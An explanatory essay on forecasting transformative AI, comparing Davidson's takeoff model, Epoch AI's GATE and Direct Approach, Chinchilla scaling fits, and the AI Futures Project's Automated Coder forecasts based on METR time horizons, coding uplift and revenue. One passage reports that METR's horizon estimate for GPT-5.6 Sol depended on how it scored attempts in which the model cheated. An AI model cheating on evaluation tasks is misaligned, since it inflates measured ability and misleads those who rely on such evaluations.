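Comparisons between brains suggest a much narrower gap. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 24 such steps, which would add some 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and AI's strengths are distributed differently from a person's. Davidson points out that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, yet calculators have done this for decades.

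His figure of four is a compromise between these results. At the pace in the worked example, and without AI's help, a gap of one order of magnitude would take two years to cross and a gap of eight would take 16. The answer therefore depends heavily on which comparison one trusts.

Ordering the tasks also takes judgement, because the computation a task needs depends on how developers train for it and what data they have. AlphaStar and GPT-1, an early language model, had similar numbers of parameters, but AlphaStar took about 10,000 times as much computation to train. If a company found a cheap way to record how accountants work, accountancy might move a long way down the order even though the work itself was no simpler.

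Epoch AI accepts much of this criticism. Tasks in GATE differ only in how hard they are to automate, although AI has progressed more slowly on physical work than on mental work. The model also leaves out data, and it can't distinguish an improvement that makes existing AI cheaper from a breakthrough that opens up new tasks. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would then help much less than the formula implies.

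Davidson calls the gap very uncertain and admits that his measures of capability might be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". His best reply, which doesn't depend on a particular gap, is that three claims are hard to reconcile: that AI short of AGI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI won't take an extreme amount of training, and that decades will separate the two. If weaker AI earned that much, investment would rise sharply and AI would speed up research, so developers would probably reach AGI within about ten years. This is a good argument against a very slow takeoff, but it doesn't help distinguish a one-year takeoff from an eight-year one, and it still assumes that more effective compute is enough to get from weaker AI to AGI.

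Epoch AI responds by letting users enter their own values and replace the formula with any other. *GATE* acknowledges that there is very little evidence for choosing many of the inputs, including those for automation, and calls for more research. In a review that Epoch AI published, Ben Golub called some of the cost assumptions controversial and wanted a clearer account of how running costs grow with the size of the model. But he thought writing the assumptions as formulas gave people "a starting point to argue about".

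That justifies building the models, but it doesn't make their dates reliable. The 10,000 simulations show what follows from Davidson's ranges, not whether the ranges are right. For instance, he had followed Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be far too low.

To check the curve itself, someone would have to list the tasks people did in 2020, weight them by pay, and find out what share AI could take over after a year of adjustment. They would then have to repeat this for AI trained with more computation. Davidson expects even the first step, measuring what share of tasks AI can perform, to be hard in practice.

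## A target defined by being indistinguishable from human work

Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra's comparison with the brain, and GATE's users enter their own. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to calculate the requirement without comparing models to the brain. They asked how much training a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's over the length of an important task, such as writing a scientific paper. Their method became known as the Direct Approach.

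This definition assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose a chess grandmaster has to watch a model play 250 moves, on average, before she can reliably tell it from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner, so she could rarely identify the model within one game. The model must then play about as well as a grandmaster, because weak moves would reveal it sooner. Barnett and Besiroglu use the term *k*-performance for the amount of the model's output that the judge needs to see.

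A system can be highly capable without its work being indistinguishable from a human's. For example, a program can be very good at Go but easy to recognise because it plays moves that no person would.

### How many tokens a judge needs

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats. Researchers call the average error over a text the loss. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since people don't always write the most likely word. The excess error, *e*, is the model's loss minus the perfect predictor's.

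Now imagine an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the person and the model each are to write any given token. She reads a text by one of them, starting with even odds, and each token shifts the odds a little. On average, the logarithm of the odds moves about *e* per token towards the truth. Being 90% confident means having odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so she needs roughly

2.2 / *e* tokens.

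To pass for human over 10,000 tokens, a model needs an excess error of about 0.0002 nats per token. At that level, a perfect predictor would typically give the next token a probability only about 0.02% higher than the model does.

Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula gives 1.76 / *e* because a judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten. When she is wrong, she has moved 2.2 in the wrong direction, so her average movement towards the truth is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. The model then has to be slightly more accurate, which takes about four times as much training computation, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

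### How much training that takes

Barnett and Besiroglu took the link between error and computation from the Chinchilla study, in which DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes. It fitted the formula

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the perfect predictor's. The other two terms make up the excess error. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. If developers divide their computation between size and data in the best way, reducing the excess error tenfold takes about three million times as much computation.

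The study's best-known model, also called Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it an excess error of about 0.23 nats per token, so an ideal judge could distinguish its text from human writing after ten tokens. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, a model would need a thousandth of that error. Training it would take about 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's estimate of the computation done over the whole of evolution.

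No real reader is an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a "slowdown factor". With a factor of 10, a person needs ten times as many tokens as an ideal judge to tell the model's text from a human's, perhaps because she notices only a tenth of the clues. A model that has to fool her for 10,000 tokens therefore has to fool an ideal judge for only 1,000.

| Slowdown factor | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Excess error allowed | Training FLOP |
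|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 10⁴³ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10³⁷ |
| 53 | 190 | 0.012 | 10³² |
| 290 | 34 | 0.064 | 10²⁷ |

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. Their median estimate was 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. The compute requirement varies by about ten orders of magnitude across this range alone.

In their report, Barnett and Besiroglu also guessed the length of the task, putting 70% of the probability between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. This adds another range of nearly eleven orders of magnitude. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution runs from roughly 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

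Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gives a narrower range, with a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. He considers 10⁴⁰ FLOP a reasonable hard upper limit. He suggests estimating the length of text over which Chinchilla can reason coherently, then extrapolating. If an expert needs 200 tokens to tell Chinchilla's text from a human's, a model that can pass as human for 10,000 tokens, 50 times as long, would need about 10¹¹ times Chinchilla's training compute, or roughly 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

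### Why it is an upper bound

Copying an expert perfectly is harder than being as useful as one. For example, a model might make scientific discoveries in a style no scientist would use. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore describe their figure as a soft upper bound on the computation needed. Developers might also find a method that needs less computation, which is true of Cotra's date as well.

Epoch AI later turned the bound into a central estimate. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, so it moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a log scale. For example, a bound of 10³² FLOP became an estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of requirements close to 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of that size hadn't produced transformative AI.

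With these adjustments and projections of spending, prices and algorithms, Epoch AI's model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029. Epoch AI says these outputs do not represent its authors' overall views.

The forecast dates are also sensitive to the guesses. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version of the model with a median of 2033. Making the required text ten times longer moved the median to 2057. Assuming judges were only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076.

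### What changes from Cotra's target

Cotra could not say what a partly trained transformative model should be able to do, so her method makes no testable predictions before training ends. The Direct Approach predicts how long a text a model can write before a judge recognises it as machine-written, which people can test on existing models.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would reward them for being quick and right about 90% of the time, then compare them with an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested calculating the bound for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with the computation it actually took to master those games.

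If Cotra's horizon, the wait for feedback in training, is ten times longer, her training requirement is ten times higher. In the Direct Approach, the requirement depends on how much text must pass for human, and ten times as much text multiplies it by about three million. Someone who uses the Direct Approach therefore has to be much surer of the text length than someone who uses Cotra's method has to be of the horizon.

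The method doesn't determine how long a text a model would have to write to transform the economy. Epoch AI chose the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens on average by its estimate, because it thinks automating science would probably speed up growth a great deal. Barnett argues that a model could write good, honest papers only if it could also do the work behind them, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

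A paper's length is a poor measure of that work, though. A physicist might spend three years on an equation that fits on one line. If the model has to reproduce her notes, failed experiments and emails as well as her paper, the text could easily be a hundred times longer. By the Chinchilla formula, this would raise the compute requirement by 13 orders of magnitude.

The Direct Approach replaces only the training requirement, so other models can use its result. One reader of Barnett's post entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates of about 2029 and 2044.

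### Whether the judge can detect incompetence

The slowdown factor reduces the compute needed to reach the target, but it also weakens the assumption that a model must be competent if its writing passes as human. With a factor of 53, an ideal judge would identify the text as a model's after about 190 tokens, roughly a third of a page, while an ordinary expert could read the whole paper without noticing anything wrong.

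The judge might miss something harmless, such as unusual comma use, or a measurement the model made up, which no reader could detect without repeating the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which would help her find such faults. But a better judge has a lower slowdown factor, and lowering it from 53 to 10 raises the training requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude.

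*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) raises the related problem that a model might write almost exactly like a person most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake, as image generators did with hands. Its average error would be low, yet a judge would be certain that a model wrote the text as soon as she saw the mistake. The review also questions the assumption that people simply learn from evidence more slowly than an ideal judge, since they could notice this and correct for it. People probably also misread some clues as evidence for the wrong answer. The review still calls the approach elegant and the assumptions generally reasonable.

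### Extrapolating the scaling law

The requirement of 10³² FLOP is more than 100 million times what Chinchilla took to train, and small errors in the formula become large when it is extrapolated that far. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that DeepMind's fit didn't match them well, because the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected values, the requirement in the example above falls from 10³² to about 10³⁰ FLOP. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into Barnett and Besiroglu's original program, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

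Better fitting doesn't remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other formulas that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest run, these formulas disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 about the computation needed to reach the same loss. Part of this disagreement arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

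*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the study's advice on how to divide computation between parameters and data. This is only a partial defence, because that advice could be right even if the formula is wrong about how far the loss will eventually fall.

Developers would also struggle to tell from a model's loss whether it had reached the target. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate *E* with a standard error of 0.03 nats, while the loss of the model in the example may exceed *E* by only 0.012 nats. Developers would have to test the model on human judges instead.

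Data may run out before computation does. With a slowdown factor of 53, the original formula requires about 8 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, or around ten million for every person alive. Scientific writing is much scarcer. Epoch AI cites a study of 120 million papers, which would contain less than a trillion tokens at the study's average paper length. The corrected formula needs about 50 times less data than the original, and more data-efficient learning would reduce the requirement further. But Chinchilla's formula describes learning from internet text, and nobody knows whether models would learn scientific reasoning at the same rate.

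### Whether imitation is the route

A reader objected to Barnett that a model that copies existing papers well might only repeat what scientists already know, since a new scientific result differs from everything in the training data. Barnett replied that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poetry, and he thought they were learning to do what people do when they write. Original poetry is some evidence that models do more than repeat, but it doesn't show that they can produce new scientific results that are true.

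Progress since 2024 is a bigger problem for a target defined by imitation. Developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. Such a model might solve a maths problem by writing thousands of words that no mathematician would write. This training can make the model better at maths without making its text any more like a person's. The Chinchilla formula also has no term for how long a model reasons.

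Even before reasoning models, the length of text a model can write while passing for human may have been a poor measure of its usefulness. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation to train as the model before, and each was a very noticeable improvement. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase only about doubles the length of text a judge needs to tell the model from a human. Better algorithms added to the gain, but passing for human over 400 tokens instead of 200 doesn't sound like a great advance.

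Barnett and Besiroglu claimed only an upper bound, so a faster route doesn't prove them wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved its open mathematics problem when developers were probably still well short of 10³² FLOP, even after allowing for better algorithms. But the further below the bound such abilities appear, the less the bound helps anyone predict them. Barnett acknowledged that the bound might be so far above the true requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless".

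He also thought that forecasters might need benchmark results instead of loss. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), another Epoch AI study, found that overall scores on two broad sets of tests rose fairly smoothly over five orders of magnitude of computation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy on several popular benchmarks could be predicted directly from the training budget, without estimating loss. A forecaster who uses benchmarks doesn't have to assume that AI will imitate people, but still has to decide which score would mean that AI could transform the economy.

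## A target tied to observed performance

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a benchmark to forecast when AI could take over the programming at the leading AI company, without requiring a judgment about which score would transform the economy. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released the model in December 2025 and revised it in April and August 2026.

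### What one company would give up

The model's main target is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company without the company's programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) describes the target as reached when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Like Cotra's definition, this one depends on something that will probably never happen, but it concerns one company instead of the world economy. It compares a version of the company that has AI and no engineers with a version that has engineers and no AI. The company's managers could have an informed opinion about how the two would compare, and the comparison doesn't depend on how slowly hospitals or banks adopt AI. Running costs matter too, because an AI that the company could afford to run only occasionally wouldn't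 replace many engineers.

The layoff test is easier to pass than it sounds, because AI alone only has to match what the engineers could do without it. Suppose engineers with AI get 20 times as much coding done as they would without it. If the company gave up AI, its coding would fall to a twentieth of the present rate, so it would rather lose the engineers as long as AI alone could manage more than that. The engineers may therefore still be making a huge difference when AI first passes the test.

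The group mostly avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because people define it so differently. It starts with coding because its model is mainly about how AI speeds up research on AI software. Once AI can do the coding, the main human contribution left is what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The later milestones depend on it:

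| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI software research, with taste as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

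Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest of these to Davidson's definition of AGI. The group warns that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The Automated Coder could arrive long before the last milestone. With Lifland's December inputs, AI progressed from one to the other within three years in only 43% of simulations. He raised his own estimate to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

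### From the length of a task to a training requirement

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates this horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks, mostly in software, from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026).

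The AI Futures Project sets its target using the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Each forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model relates the horizons of existing AI to effective compute, then extends that relationship to the required horizon to estimate the effective compute needed. Cotra had estimated the compute needed from the brain. The model then projects when a developer will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. The AI Futures Project thinks that the brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good track record, but that by 2025 benchmark trends were better evidence of how much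 training AI would need.

The extrapolation depends on whether the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the forecasters expect each doubling to come more easily than the last. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

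The table gives a simplified estimate of the years needed to get from a 27-minute horizon to various required horizons, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The calculation ignores AI's help with research and any changes in the growth of computation.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, then 10% quicker each time |
|---|---|---|---|
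| One month | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| One year | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Three years | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 8.6 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

Kokotajlo was unsure whether the Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, that uncertainty shifts the forecast date by about three and a half years. If the doublings get quicker, it shifts the date by less than one year. The difference between Cotra's short and long horizons shifted the date by about 17 years at the pace she assumed.

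The shape of the trend can matter more than the required length. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating trend with a steady one and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030.

### What moved the dates in April 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the table's arithmetic, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about nine months at his earlier doubling time, six months at his new one, and less than two months if successive doublings get faster. The lower requirement probably explains less than half of the shift.

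Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the AI Futures Project mentions no change in his requirement. It gives three other reasons for the earlier dates: both men switched to METR's new set of tasks, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. For a requirement of three years, going from 5.5 months to 4 makes the date in the table about 20 months earlier.

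Kokotajlo had changed his guess about which benchmark result would indicate an Automated Coder, but not what he meant by the term. In her 2022 update, Cotra had instead decided that a less capable AI would be enough.

An earlier revision of the model moved the date further than either the new evidence or the lower requirement did in April. With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a slightly more demanding coding milestone for January 2027. The December model predicted the same milestone for December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two years of this five-year delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. They attribute about a year each to slower growth in computation and staff, research having to wait for experiments, and other input changes.

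### Where the time horizon stops being useful

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A working year is 125 times as long, so nobody can use those tasks to check whether an AI has reached Kokotajlo's requirement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. At one doubling every four months, that range represents about a year and a half of progress.

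Writing longer tasks and paying people to complete them gets expensive. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was still steady or had started to rise much faster. He also pointed out that the people who set the times for METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that its curve-fitting can occasionally give a better model a shorter horizon.

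The 50% horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. An Automated Coder would have to take over that work, so a forecaster who relies on METR's tasks may expect it a few months too early.

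By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite time horizon would show that an AI was an Automated Coder. It kept the time-horizon method but added two others, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money AI companies make.

### How much faster programmers work

Coding uplift is the speed of a company's programmers with AI divided by their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If *U* is the present uplift, *V* the uplift when the Automated Coder arrives and *D* the doubling time in months, the wait is

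*D* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Those guesses give 21 months, or about May 2028. The full model puts the final uplift at 32 in the median case, which would add less than four months. This low sensitivity to the final level is the main advantage over the time horizon, where it's very hard to say what level an Automated Coder would need.

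The present uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4 in an April survey. The table shows the number of months from August 2026 until uplift reaches 20.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
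|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 23 | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 15 | 21 |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 9 | 13 |

The doubling times also come from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later. The part above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. The later model was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

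If staff always exaggerate the real gain by the same factor, say two, the doubling time doesn't change. But the two surveys aren't quite comparable. The 1.25 is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 comes from a later survey and is a different kind of average. Some of the apparent growth may come from the change in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

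The full model uses the present uplift and its growth to estimate how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed. It then calculates the effective compute at which AI could do all of them well enough to pass the layoff test. With this method, nobody has to enter a training requirement or guess a horizon.

### What revenue adds

For the revenue method, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend this trend and guess how much revenue a company would have when its AI first became an Automated Coder.

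Measuring revenue partly restores the focus on economic effect, which Cotra had replaced with a level of ability. A customer who keeps paying for a model presumably finds it useful despite its mistakes and the trouble of fitting it into their work, neither of which a time horizon measures. Revenue is also easier for outsiders to track than programmers' impressions of their own speed.

In December, the group had also considered a cruder version that extrapolates revenue instead of using a coding target. Leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the present world economy, around the end of 2031. Few people would deny that such an economy had been transformed. But the group acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off, and AI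 companies' revenue could level off well before reaching $100 trillion.

A given revenue can correspond to different levels of ability. Suppose a model saves a firm $100 on a task. A developer with no rivals might charge $80, while competition might force the price down to $4. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the developer facing competition earns a twentieth as much from the same number of tasks. If revenue grew sixfold a year, it would take about 20 months to make up the difference. A reader of the August update made a similar point, that competition could hold revenue down however capable models became.

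Revenue can also rise without the models improving, because more firms start using them or a developer uses more of its chips to serve customers. Another reader distrusted the 2026 figures because they included trial projects and computing deals that suppliers had helped finance. When revenue is the measure, a rush of new customers could make AI look more capable than it is, whereas in Cotra's framework low use could hide a transformative ability.

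The AI Futures Project accepts that revenue depends on more than ability. Although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, the forecasters expected a slowdown and used central growth rates of fivefold to sevenfold. They gave the most weight to uplift.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had chosen his inputs without working out the results. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but the methods share most of the same model, and the forecasters already had a rough idea of when they expected the Automated Coder. They admit that this expectation may have influenced them, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he chose his inputs for it. The dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation wouldn't show that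 the forecasts were wrong.

### The revision of November 2026

In November 2026, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR published an estimate of how much faster the company was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

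Staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right and coding had sped up as much as the rest of their work, Kokotajlo's formula would put the Automated Coder four months away. METR regarded these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them. The speed of the company's progress is probably a better measure of what AI contributes to research, but it doesn't measure coding uplift.

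Revenue would not have reflected part of this acceleration, because the acceleration was clearest in models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in pace.

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts five days after METR's report, which was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 and now expected one in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that all the forecasters thought one was likely to arrive that year if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher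 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

METR's figure could be misleading in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision by saying that revealing what drove the acceleration would help other developers go faster.
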